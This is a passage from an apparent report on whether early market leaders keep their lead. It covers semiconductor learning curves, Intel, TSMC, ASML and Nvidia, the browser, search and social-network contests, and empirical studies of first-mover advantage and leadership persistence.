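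Spillovers help the follower more because the leader has made more chips for it to learn from. Learning from other firms narrows the gap further. According to Irwin and Klenow, the rest of the world had typically made more than three times as many chips as any single firm. If other companies have made 2,300 chips in this example, the leader's experience rises to 1,600 and the follower's to 1,133. The leader's cost is then only about 10 percent lower than the follower's.

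Experience with one generation of chips also did little to help a firm make the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable benefit in only two of the seven cases they tested. When the 64K chip replaced the 16K, seven new firms entered the market and five left. A leader in memory chips therefore had to rebuild much of its cost advantage every few years, which helps to explain why the lead moved from Intel to Mostek to Japanese firms.

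Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's cost from the market price and its share of sales, assuming that firms with lower costs sell more. In their model, cost is 20 percent below the price for a firm with 36 percent of the market, but only 5 percent below it for a firm with 9 percent. If some firms sold more for other reasons, such as a better reputation, the estimates would be wrong. They also could not tell from the data how knowledge travelled. Firms with joint ventures did not seem to learn more from their partners than from other companies.

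Other studies agree about spillovers but not about how much experience carries over from one chip generation to the next. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data when the power is off. He too found that firms learn mostly from their own production and partly from rivals, but that experience with one generation often helped with the next, which would favour established firms. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* adds that learning in DRAM looks weaker after accounting for firms making several generations at once.

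Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, provide newer evidence from foundries, which make chips that other companies design. Using data from 2004 to 2019, they estimate that costs fall by about 22 percent each time experience doubles. They find strong spillovers across borders, but also that experience with one technology helps a foundry with others.

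They warn that these spillovers depend on firms choosing to license technology, do research together, and share customers who carry knowledge from one factory to another, all of which firms can stop doing. They also found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. A leader that stopped its knowledge from spreading would have an advantage closer to the 49 percent in the example than to the 10 percent.

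### Intel and TSMC

When Intel gave up DRAM, it already had another important product, the microprocessor, a single chip that runs a computer's programs. IBM had chosen an Intel microprocessor for its personal computer in 1981. Programs written for that computer ran only on compatible processors, so other computer makers had a strong reason to buy from Intel too. Each new Intel processor could run the old programs, so this network effect protected the company much better than its experience had in memory chips.

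IBM insisted on a second supplier, so Intel had to license its design to AMD. Intel later stopped sharing new designs and released them faster. By 1998 its revenue was $22.7 billion, more than the next three chipmakers combined. This money paid for the best factories in the industry, and AMD struggled to keep up.

Intel lost its manufacturing lead in the late 2010s, during years of trouble with a new process it called 10-nanometre. TSMC began mass production with a comparable process in 2018, before Intel's was ready for large volumes. In Asia Times, Henry Kressel, a semiconductor engineer and investor, blames Intel's decision to pack as many transistors as possible onto each wafer. The method was complex and too many chips failed, while TSMC accepted a lower density and got its chips into production. American memory makers had made a similar mistake with the 64K chip. Kressel doesn't mention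 that TSMC also gained more experience by making enormous numbers of smartphone chips, a market Intel had largely missed.

Intel lost its lead in manufacturing but still sold more than two-thirds of the processors that run standard PC software in 2025, because old programs continued to protect its design. However, AMD had gained a lot of ground by having TSMC make its chips.

Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips. At the time, most chip companies designed and made their own products. TSMC offered to make chips for anyone, so a new chip company no longer needed its own factory. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that firms without factories now make up about 90 percent of chip companies and earn a third of the industry's revenue.

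TSMC had about 70 percent of foundry revenue in 2025, and Samsung, the second-largest, had about 7 percent. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips was around 90 percent. Several advantages protect it. A leading factory costs roughly $20 billion and has to stay busy to pay for itself, which is easier with orders from Apple, Nvidia, AMD and hundreds of others. Those orders also give TSMC more practice than any rival. Its customers design each chip for a particular manufacturing process and would have to redo much of the work to move elsewhere. And because TSMC sells no chips of its own, customers can show it their designs without helping a competitor. Samsung and Intel find it harder to offer that assurance.

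Governments are now paying to create alternatives, as European governments did with Airbus. China claims Taiwan, and a war or blockade could cut off most of the world's advanced chips. The United States, Japan and the European Union have all subsidised new factories, including some of TSMC's. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. So far this spending has done more to move some of TSMC's production abroad than to reduce its lead.

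### ASML and Nvidia

TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. American firms led the lithography market first, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon took over in the 1980s. ASML started in 1984 as a joint venture of Philips and another Dutch firm, and passed Nikon and Canon in the early 2000s.

ASML's most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is about a fourteenth of that used in the previous generation, so they can print much finer patterns. To make this light, the machine hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off extremely smooth mirrors. ASML needed about two decades to make this work in a factory. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to buy shares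 in the company and help pay for its research.

ASML has 100 percent of the market for EUV machines, the clearest monopoly in the chip industry. Nikon and Canon both worked on EUV and gave up. The cost of development explains only part of the monopoly. ASML spent more than €6 billion to develop EUV and sold nearly €12 billion worth of the machines in 2025. In the simple model of sunk costs, a market that large has room for a second firm. But a new rival would need many years to solve the same problems, while ASML kept improving its machines. It would also need mirrors as good as those made by the German company Zeiss, ASML's exclusive partner.

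The most serious attempt to copy ASML's EUV machine is in China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. China has a particular reason to try, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed ASML to sell it an EUV machine. Governments can therefore contest ASML's power by restricting its choice of customers.

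Nvidia's lead depends more on software. The company began by making graphics processors for video games. These chips do many simple calculations at once, and in 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers use them for other work. In the early 2010s, researchers found that Nvidia's chips were very good at training neural networks, which also takes huge numbers of simple calculations. Programmers have since written a great deal of AI software for CUDA, which makes it costly to switch to another company's chips.

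By most estimates, Nvidia had 80 to 90 percent of the revenue from AI chips in 2025. Its total sales in the financial year ending in January 2026 were about $216 billion. AMD's whole data-centre business, which also sells ordinary processors, had sales of about $17 billion in 2025. Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power is lower, perhaps 60 percent, because Google and Amazon design many of the chips in their own data centres.

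These big customers are also the greatest danger to Nvidia. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing can justify hiring hundreds of engineers to rewrite its programs for another chip, especially since Nvidia charges more than three times what its products cost to make, while a university laboratory has little reason to switch. CUDA's network effect is therefore weaker than the one that protected Intel, whose processors went to millions of separate households and offices.

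Nvidia also cannot make its own chips. TSMC manufactures its best ones using ASML's machines, and SK Hynix supplies much of the memory. AI developers depend on all of these companies, but none of them controls the others. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone, including those of Nvidia's competitors. It dropped the deal in 2022 after regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union objected.

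## Internet browsers, search engines and social networks

A company that runs a website or gives away software can reach hundreds of millions more people at little extra cost, whereas a chipmaker has to build more factories to double its sales. Many internet products also have network effects. These conditions make it easier for one firm to take a whole market, and Beraja and Buera note that several digital industries concentrated rapidly as they matured.

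Financial Advisor quotes a 2013 prediction by the investor Marc Andreessen that technology markets are generally winner-take-all, with about 90 percent of the profits going to the leading firm, 10 percent to the second and nothing to the rest. Andreessen had co-founded Netscape, which led the browser market and then suddenly lost that lead.

### Netscape, Internet Explorer and Chrome

Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first web browser in 1990, but few people used the web until 1993, when Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina released Mosaic at a University of Illinois research centre. Mosaic could show pictures and text together. Andreessen left to start Netscape with Jim Clark in April 1994. Their browser, Navigator, had most of the market within months of its release. Microsoft licensed Mosaic's code and released Internet Explorer in August 1995.

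The table shows each browser's percentage share of use. The first three rows come from a judge's 1999 findings in the U.S. government's case against Microsoft, which appear in the Department of Justice's *The Success of Microsoft’s Effort to Maximize Internet Explorer’s Usage Share* (2006). The figures from 2008 onwards come from StatCounter, which counts page views on a large sample of websites. A dash means the browser was not yet available or had been withdrawn.

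| Date | Netscape | Internet Explorer | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | over 80 | about 5 | – |
| November 1997 | 55 | 36 | – |
| Late summer 1998 | about 50 | about 50 | – |
| 2001 | under 10 | over 90 | – |
| September 2008 | – | 67 | about 1 |
| September 2010 | – | 49.9 | 11.5 |
| May 2012 | – | 32.1 | 32.4 |
| October 2026 | – | – | 68.8 |

Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away to protect the network effect of Windows. If developers began writing programs that ran inside Navigator, those programs would work on any computer, and customers would have less reason to buy Windows.

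Microsoft's executives doubted that a free browser would be enough to win over Navigator's users, so they concentrated on the two usual sources of browsers: computer makers, which preinstalled software, and internet providers (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). Microsoft included Internet Explorer with Windows, stopped computer makers from removing the obvious ways to open it, and limited how they could promote Navigator. It also gave America Online (AOL), the largest American internet provider, a place on the Windows desktop, and in return AOL made Internet Explorer its standard browser.

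These tactics were so effective because most future users were not online yet. In Microsoft's own data from February 1998, Navigator had 38 percent of new connections. If Navigator had 60 of the first 100 million users and 38 percent of the next 100 million, its share would fall from 60 to 49 percent even if nobody switched.

The judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, accepted that quality mattered too, and that Internet Explorer would have gained less if Microsoft had not made it about as good as Navigator by late 1996. But its share began rising quickly months before the first version that often beat Navigator in reviews, so he did not think better quality explained the result. He also found that including a free browser with Windows would not have been enough without the restrictions on computer makers and internet providers. Bundling, together with these restrictions, decided the contest because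 Microsoft controlled the operating system on which Navigator had to run.

Microsoft's internal model had projected a share of 60 to 68 percent for Internet Explorer by early 2001, but the browser's share passed 90 percent. AOL had bought Netscape by then but could not revive its Navigator browser.

In June 2000 Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. A year later, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) upheld part of his ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The appeal judges rejected the charge that it had tried to monopolise browsers, and told a lower court to reconsider whether it had illegally tied its browser to Windows. They also cancelled the break-up and removed Jackson from the case, partly because he had given secret interviews to journalists.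 Microsoft then settled with the government, agreeing to let computer makers promote rival software.

The appeal judges worried that the law was too slow for this industry. The earliest conduct in the case was just over six years old, which they said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". They also thought a firm in a fast-changing market might stay dominant only until the next wave of innovation, but they did not decide whether this was true of Windows.

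After Internet Explorer won the browser market, Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006, and the old one became notorious for security flaws. Netscape had published its browser's code in 1998, and the non-profit Mozilla turned it into Firefox, which it released in 2004. Google released Chrome in September 2008. It hired Firefox developers, built on browser code that Apple had made public, and advertised Chrome on its own search page, the most visited in the world.

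Internet Explorer was always easier to replace than Windows. People who replaced Windows lost the use of many programs, but those who installed Firefox could still open nearly every website and could keep Internet Explorer for the rest. The network effects that made the web valuable did not favor any one browser.

Regulators helped Internet Explorer's rivals a little. From March 2010, Microsoft had to offer European Windows users a menu of browsers. The head of StatCounter, which measures browser use, gave this as one reason Internet Explorer fell below half of worldwide use that September (Weintraub, 2010, *Chrome explodes at the expense of IE*). Internet Explorer's European share dropped by six percentage points in a year, but Chrome was also growing quickly in North America, which had no such menu. NetApplications, another measurement company, still put Internet Explorer at almost 60 percent.

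Mangalindan's *The browser wars are back!* (2012) reported that Chrome became the most used browser in May 2012, by a third of a percentage point. Internet Explorer still led clearly in the United States and Britain, according to The Next Web's *Chrome overtakes Internet Explorer as most used browser* (2012).

Smartphones then made Microsoft's control of the PC much less useful. According to Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner’s Curse*, Google bought the phone operating system Android because it feared that Microsoft would dominate phones as it had dominated PCs. Microsoft had been selling phone software since 2000, but touch screens made that experience almost worthless, and everyone had to start again. Google installed Chrome on Android phones, using the same advantage Microsoft had used against Netscape. Chrome's share of desktop browsing reached a record 73.7 percent in September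 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Chrome market share Trends & Statistics*, but had fallen to 67 percent by October 2026.

### Google and web search

In the 1990s many people, including the economist Joshua Gans, expected telephone and cable companies to dominate the internet because they owned the lines into people's homes. Gans recalls that by the time governments had finished regulating these companies, nobody thought of them as the winners any more. The winner was Google, which did not exist when people began to worry about the telephone and cable companies.

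Google also entered its market after several competitors. Lycos, Yahoo and WebCrawler appeared in 1994, and AltaVista, which could search the full text of millions of pages, followed in December 1995. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in September 1998.

Earlier search engines relied heavily on the words on a page, so a site could move up the results by repeating a popular word. Page and Brin also used the links between pages. Their method, PageRank, gives page A a score

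P(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [P(T₁)/L(T₁) + P(T₂)/L(T₂) + …]

Here N is the number of pages on the web, T₁, T₂ and so on are the pages that link to A, L is the number of links on each of those pages, and d is usually 0.85. If a page with a score of 0.1 has five links, each link adds 0.85 × 0.1/5 = 0.017 to the score of the page it points to. A link therefore counts for more when it comes from a page with a high score and few links. The computer starts by giving every page the same score and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

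Google's competitors also had a commercial reason not to fix their search engines. Yahoo and others earned money by showing advertisements to people who stayed on their sites, whereas a good search engine sends people away. Gans thinks this conflict kept Yahoo and LookSmart from understanding what users needed. From 2000 to 2004, Yahoo used Google to answer its users' searches, which introduced millions of them to a competitor.

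Better ranking explains how Google won as a latecomer, but not why it stayed ahead, since other companies soon learned to use links too. MPGone's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), using StatCounter data, puts Google's worldwide share between 89.8 and 92.6 percent in every year since 2010. Three other explanations for this lasting lead have been important in the debate.

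Search engines use data from their users to improve their results. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and click on the third, the engine can move the third one up. Microsoft's Bing gets plenty of common searches but has much less data on rare ones. In evidence from the American government's case against Google, 93 percent of the different phrases in a sample of desktop searches appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing.

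Google auctions the advertising space beside its search results. Because it has the most users, it attracts the most advertisers and earns more from each search than its rivals do.

The third is default placement. Google pays to be the search engine that a phone or browser uses unless the owner changes it. It paid $26.3 billion for such placements in 2021, and about $20 billion to Apple alone in 2022.

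Advertising income helps Google buy default placement, which brings it more users and advertisers. In a hypothetical example, a phone's owners make 10 billion searches a year, and half of those would go to Google even if the phone came with another default. If Google earns $40 per thousand searches, losing the default would cost it $200 million. A rival that earns $20 per thousand would gain only $100 million from winning the placement, so Google can always outbid it. Google's actual rivals face the same difficulty, because they need more users to earn as much per search as Google does but cannot afford the placement that would bring them those users.

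It is hard to tell how much of Google's share comes from defaults and how much from people's preferences. About 80 percent of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser go to Bing, its default, but people who prefer Google may have stopped using Edge. An experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues is more informative. They paid American Google users to use Bing for two weeks, and about a third then chose to keep it. When they instead asked Google users to pick a search engine, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. Many people apparently stay with Google because they have never properly tried an alternative, and asking them to choose does little to change that.

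In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He accepted that Google had built the best search engine, but found that it had broken the law by using exclusive default agreements, which kept rivals from getting the users they needed to improve. Google's share of American searches had risen from 80 percent in 2009 to almost 90 percent in 2020.

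The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell Chrome. In September 2025 he refused, and he let Google keep paying for default placement, but he banned exclusive agreements and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He later limited default agreements to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

Mehta was cautious partly because new technology had changed the market since the government sued in 2020, as it had during the Microsoft case. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and people were asking it questions they would once have typed into Google. Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been in decades.

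Google's share of conventional search has hardly changed. StatCounter put it at 91.05 percent in October 2026, according to SearchLab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). Its share is lower in the United States, where Search Engine Journal puts Google at 84 percent and Bing at 10.5 percent. Google's share is also lower on desktop computers, at about 82 percent worldwide.

These percentages are a poor measure of competition from chatbots, because StatCounter counts visits that search engines send to websites. Its total excludes questions that people ask ChatGPT, as well as the 68 percent of American Google searches that, according to SearchLab, end without a click. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Google, which develops AI itself, has responded by putting AI-written answers above its search results, and Colorlib reports that 2.5 billion people use them.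 Google might keep nine-tenths of search while search becomes a smaller part of how people find information, much as IBM still dominates mainframe computers.

### Friendster, MySpace and Facebook

The first two popular American social networks both lost their leads. A social network's lead should be the safest kind, because people join to reach other users and a new network has none.

Friendster opened to the public in 2003 and attracted about three million people within months. Google offered $30 million for it that year, but its founder, Jonathan Abrams, declined. Each time someone opened a profile, the site worked out how that person was connected to others through chains of friends. As membership grew, this became too much for its computers, and pages could take 40 seconds to load. American users left, although Friendster remained popular in South-East Asia for several more years.

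Many of them went to MySpace, which employees of an internet marketing company had started in August 2003 after using Friendster. MySpace let people decorate their pages and attracted musicians, who brought their fans. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005. The next year, MySpace agreed to carry Google's advertising in exchange for at least $900 million if it met traffic targets. The deal gave MySpace a reason to add more advertisements to its already cluttered pages.

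Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook at Harvard in February 2004 and opened it to one college after another. This approach avoided most of the advantage that MySpace got from its size, because people want a network that their own friends use. At a college where 5,000 students used Facebook and 1,000 used MySpace, for example, Facebook would be far more useful to a student, even if MySpace had fifty times as many members nationwide. By late 2005, about 85 percent of students at the colleges that Facebook served had joined.

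Facebook opened to everyone over 13 in September 2006. It passed MySpace worldwide in 2008 and in the United States in 2009. Joining was free, and people could use both sites until enough of their friends had moved. News Corporation sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million.

The market was also still small. MySpace had roughly 100 million accounts when it was most powerful, while Facebook now has about three billion users. As with browsers, most eventual users had not yet chosen a product, so an early lead was easier to overturn than it looked.

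Facebook had a much stronger position once most people's families, colleagues and old classmates had joined. Google launched a competitor, Google+, in 2011 and promoted it to the users of its search engine and email. Despite its wealth and huge audience, Google could not get whole groups of friends to move together, and it gave up in 2019.

Facebook, now called Meta, also bought companies that might have replaced it. Zuckerberg wrote in a 2008 email that "it is better to buy than compete". The company bought the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission later sued to undo both purchases, but in November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ruled that it had not proved that Meta was still a monopoly.

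His main reason was TikTok. The Chinese video app chooses what to show mostly by predicting what each person will watch, so it can entertain someone who has no friends on it. Meta copied the idea, and by 2025 Americans were spending only 17 percent of their time on Facebook on posts from friends. Facebook still had its network effect, but it had become less important to what people did there.

### The strategy of growing fast

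In the late 1990s many investors believed that almost every internet market would have one winner, the company that grew first and fastest. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, call the strategy based on this belief "Get Big Fast". A company that followed it spent heavily on advertising and new customers, accepted large losses, and expected to raise its profits after its rivals gave up. When a journalist asked the head of the toy retailer eToys in 1999 about competition from Toys "R" Us and Wal-Mart, he answered that his company had the first-mover advantage, but it went bankrupt in 2001.

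Goldfarb and colleagues tested the strategy on companies that had sent business plans to one venture capital firm. These included companies that never became famous, and leaving them out would have made the strategy look better than it was. The researchers kept the 788 internet businesses that had opened a website with something to sell, and checked which were still operating in 2004, either independently or under a new owner.

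About 48 percent of the internet companies stayed in business. In a typical year around 14 percent closed, compared with 15 percent of American carmakers between 1900 and 1909 and 18 percent in the following decade. The stock market crash of 2000 to 2002 destroyed trillions of dollars of investors' wealth, but the internet companies were no more likely to close than companies in other young industries.

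Companies that raised more money were not clearly more likely to survive. Doubling a company's funding lowered its estimated risk of closing in a given year by about 1.5 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. This is surprising, because investors presumably gave the most money to the companies that looked best. However, survival is an imperfect measure of success, because venture capitalists may close a modest business that its founder would have kept running.

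The financial returns were poor too. In the sample, 138 companies had raised at least $3 million each, and $2.92 billion in total. By 2004, 69 had closed and 17 had been acquired or gone public. Investors in those 86 companies lost about 44 percent a year. Even if the other 52 had later sold for as much as the 17 did on average, the return on the whole group would have been only about 11 percent a year.

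Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that investors copied one another. An investor who sees five others back large, fast-growing companies may ignore their own doubts, assuming the five have good evidence. But the fifth may only have copied the first four. The copying could continue because nobody yet knew whether the companies would ever be profitable. It stopped in early 2000, after online shops doubled or tripled their Christmas sales but most still lost money.

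They also suspect that the belief in a single winner kept competitors out. A founder with a sensible plan for a small online shop might not have opened it if a large one already existed. The high survival rate fits this idea but is weak evidence for it, since the companies may have survived for other reasons. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, from strategy+business, contrasts the online grocer Webvan, which rushed to be first and collapsed, with FreshDirect, which spent years improving its service in New York before trying to expand.

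Poor average returns do not show that winner-take-all markets are rare. If each market has room for only one winner, most entrants will fail, and a sample of 788 companies could easily miss one as successful as Google. Goldfarb and colleagues cite another study of venture investments, which found that dot-com investments had made money overall by the end of 2001, almost entirely because of a handful of companies funded between 1995 and 1997. The survival rate is better evidence against the investors' belief. If nearly every internet market had supported only one company, we would expect far fewer than half of the entrants to have survived.

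The internet provides the strongest historical support for winner-take-all outcomes. ASML's monopoly in chipmaking machines is more complete than Google's in search, but internet companies came close to monopoly in several markets. Internet Explorer came close to a monopoly in browsers within six years of its release. Amazon and eBay, which both opened in 1995, show that an early leader could last.

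But being early was neither necessary nor sufficient to lead these markets. Google entered search four years after Lycos and Yahoo, Facebook followed two popular networks, and Chrome came out almost 14 years after Navigator. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) points out that Google, which now leads the browser market, did not exist when Netscape and Microsoft were fighting over it in 1996 and 1997.

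## How often early leaders last, and why

Netscape lost its lead in about four years, while Google has kept its lead for at least seventeen. A few famous companies cannot show which outcome is more common, so researchers have traced what happened to early firms across dozens of products. Their results differ greatly, mainly because some studies counted only firms that survived.

### Surveys of surviving firms

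In the 1980s, the main evidence that entering a market first gives a company an advantage came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database of companies' answers to questions about their own businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* gives the average market shares as about 30 percent for pioneers, 19 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants. More than 70 percent of market leaders were pioneers.

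Some of this advantage came from the way PIMS collected its data. Companies that had already failed could not answer the questions, so the averages include only pioneers that survived, a flaw known as survivorship bias.

The definition of a pioneer was also loose. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) points out that PIMS asked whether a business was "one of the pioneers", not whether it was the first to sell. About 52 percent of businesses put themselves in this group, including several competitors in the same market. The answer usually came from one employee, who might know little about events decades earlier. Successful companies also tend to acquire a reputation for having been first. About 30 companies were already making copiers when Xerox entered the market in 1959, but many people think Xerox sold the first one.

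### Counting the failures

Golder and Tellis tried to avoid these problems by reading what people had written when each product was new. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants.

They identified the true pioneer in 36 categories, from sewing machines to personal computers. They also identified each early leader, the firm with the largest share while the market was first growing fast. The table compares their results with those from PIMS, in percent.

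| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | about 30 | 10 | 28 |
| Leading the market when surveyed | almost 50 | 11 | 53 |
| Failed | not counted | 47 | 8 |

Survivorship bias explains about half of the difference between pioneers' average market share in Golder and Tellis's sample, about 10 percent, and in PIMS, 30 percent. Of the 36 pioneers in the sample, 17 had stopped selling the product under their original brand, so their share was zero. The other 19 had an average share of 19 percent, which brings the average for all 36 to about 10 percent. Golder and Tellis attribute the remaining difference, between 19 and 30 percent, to other causes, such as the looser definition of a pioneer in PIMS.

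They had chosen many of the categories in ways that should have helped pioneers. Seven had a famous supposed pioneer, such as Polaroid. Another twelve came from an *Advertising Age* list of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 of which still led in 1983. Even so, only four of the 36 pioneers were leading: Crisco shortening, Coca-Cola, Bell telephones and RCA colour televisions. Of these, only Crisco was in a category taken from the list. The list is therefore evidence that established leaders can last, but not that the first seller usually becomes one.

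Early leaders did far better than pioneers, although they entered the market 13 years later on average, or five years later for products introduced after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis think early leaders succeeded because they foresaw a large market and spent heavily to build it. They also suspect that many self-described pioneers in PIMS were really early leaders, since PIMS pioneers and early leaders have almost the same average market share.

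The AI forecast concerns early leaders more than pioneers, so the 53 percent figure is more relevant. It suggests that an early leader has a roughly even chance of still leading decades later, though the average share of 28 percent is far below a monopoly. Which company counts as the early leader also depends on when the researcher decides the market's fast growth began. For American cars, a date of 1904 makes it Olds, which lost first place within two years, while 1912 makes it Ford, which led until the late 1920s.

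Pioneers did even worse in Abel's (1995) *First Mover or Follower Advantage in a Dynamic Market*, a study of 52 consumer and industrial products. Only four of the 52 first entrants (7.7 percent) remained market leaders, and the average market share of first entrants was 4.3 percent. Of the firms that came to dominate, 97 percent had entered as followers, on average 9.3 years after the first firm. In more than 80 percent of the categories, people had come to regard a successful follower as the pioneer.

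Abel also found that 46 percent of first entrants, the largest group, were small firms new to the industry, while large established companies made up about 60 percent of the firms that later dominated. Many pioneers may therefore have failed because they were small rather than because they were first. A rich company that entered first might do much better than these averages.

Other studies find some benefit in being first. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* compared surviving brands in 34 categories of everyday consumer goods and found that pioneers had larger market shares, but that the second firm to enter caught up after more than two decades. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral study of industrial goods, found that pioneers survived better than early followers when the product improved on an existing one, but that 55 pioneers of really new products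 survived no better than 101 early followers.

Market share can also be misleading, because a pioneer that eventually failed may have earned good profits first. But in a 2003 study cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers were on average less profitable in the long run.

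Pioneers also have less time alone in the market than they once did. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major product innovations. Around 1900, competitors took almost 33 years on average to begin entering the market. For products introduced between 1967 and 1986, they took an average of 3.4 years.

### How long a lead would last by chance

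Whether 20 years at the top is a long time depends on how long we would expect a leader with no advantage to stay there. The economist John Sutton worked out such a benchmark. His 2004 paper, *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, used yearly market shares from the mid-1970s to 1999 in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, including beer, cars, colour film and pocket calculators. He chose Japan partly because mergers between leading firms were rare there.

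He found that larger firms' shares vary more, but less than in proportion to their size. A firm with 36 percent of a market typically gains or loses three times as many percentage points a year as a firm with 4 percent, although it is nine times as large. The square root of a firm's share therefore varies by about the same amount for every firm in an industry. Sutton used this to measure the gap between the two largest firms:

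g = (√m₁ − √m₂) / (σ√2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two firms' market shares, and σ is the typical yearly change in the square root of a share. If the shares change only by chance, g follows a random walk, rising or falling each year by an unpredictable amount whose typical size is 1. The second firm overtakes the first when g reaches zero.

Suppose the leader has 36 percent of a market, the second firm has 25 percent, and σ is 0.2. The leader's share typically changes by about 2.4 percentage points a year, and g starts at 1/(0.2 × 1.41), or about 3.5. Over 25 years the random steps typically add up to about 5, which is enough to close the gap, but half the time they favour the leader. The second firm has only about a 48 percent chance of overtaking at any point in those 25 years, so a leader that is no better than its rival can easily stay in front that long.

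In one of Sutton's counts, the second-largest firm overtook the leader in 11 of the 45 industries within 15 years. Luck alone would have produced 14.7 on average, and anything from 9.4 to 18.9 would have been unsurprising. He repeated the count from different starting years, and in two of the four counts there were too few overtakings for luck to be a good explanation. He also looked at 18 industries where the top two firms had already changed places. If the firms had then been equally capable, about nine pairs should have changed places again in the second half of the remaining years, but only five did.

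The published version, Sutton (2007), concludes that leaders last longer than they would by chance in at least some industries. The effect is small, and Sutton found no single cause. For example, makers of both cash registers and margarine kept introducing new products. Market shares changed sharply in cash registers as one firm after another gained a technical advantage, but they hardly moved in margarine because every maker quickly copied its rivals' successes.

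No new entrant overtook a leader in any of the 45 industries. On the internet, however, Google and Facebook both overtook earlier leaders, which suggests that Sutton's results apply better to established industries than to young ones.

Other estimates of how long leaders last vary widely. Kato and Honjo (2009), in *The persistence of market leadership*, put the average at 20 years for Japanese manufacturing from 1975. Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013), in *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, tracked 125 product categories between 1921 and 2010. The time it took for half of the leading brands to lose their position ranged from 12 to 52 years. Leads were shorter in recent periods, and shorter for clothing and durable goods than for food.

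According to the Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*, 95 percent of leading brands keep their position from one year to the next. If 5 percent lost it every year, half would lose the lead in less than 14 years. Out of 500 leaders, 330 kept the lead, and a former leader returned to first place in only 18 cases. Boeing did regain its lead over Airbus, but it had only one serious rival and years of orders in hand.

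### The four industries compared

The next table divides the car, aircraft, semiconductor and internet industries into eight markets and compares the early leader in each with the firm that has led it the longest.

| Market | Early leader and length of lead | What ended or protected the early lead | Longest lead so far | Large firms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Olds, 3 years | Its founder left after a quarrel with his backers | General Motors, 77 years | 3 in the United States after 1930 |
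| Aircraft | Wright brothers, under 6 years | Rivals saw their plane fly and built better ones | Boeing, about 40 years, in jet airliners | 2 makers of large jets |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | Intel, at least 4 years | Rivals had better designs for the next generations | Samsung, about 30 years | 3 |
| PC processors | Intel, 45 years so far | Old programs need compatible chips | Intel | 2 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, from the start | Nobody else has a machine that works in a factory | ASML | 1 |
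| Web browsers | Netscape, about 4 years | Microsoft used its control of Windows | Chrome, 14 years so far | Several, but Chrome has 69 percent |
| Web search | Yahoo, AltaVista and others, a few years | Google ranked pages better | Google, at least 17 years so far | Several, but Google has 91 percent |
| Social networks | Friendster, about 1 year | Slow pages drove users to MySpace | Facebook, 18 years so far | Several |

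Only Intel's processors and ASML's machines kept their early lead. In the other six markets, the early leader lost its place within a few years, and a later entrant led for much longer. Early leaders did worse here than Golder and Tellis found, partly because the table lists the first firm with a clear lead, however small the market was at the time.

Network effects protected some of the longest leads, including those of Intel and Facebook, but they did not protect Friendster or MySpace, mostly because those two led before most future users had joined any social network. According to UCLA Anderson Review, recent research on digital platforms found a similar result. Network effects make an established leader hard to challenge, but they also make going first risky, because nobody yet knows what users will want.

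The most effective way to take a market from another firm was to control a bottleneck, something that competitors or their customers had to use. Microsoft and then Google won the browser market this way. The strategy works only for a firm that already controls the bottleneck, and only until customers find a way around it, as they did when they began to browse the web on phones.

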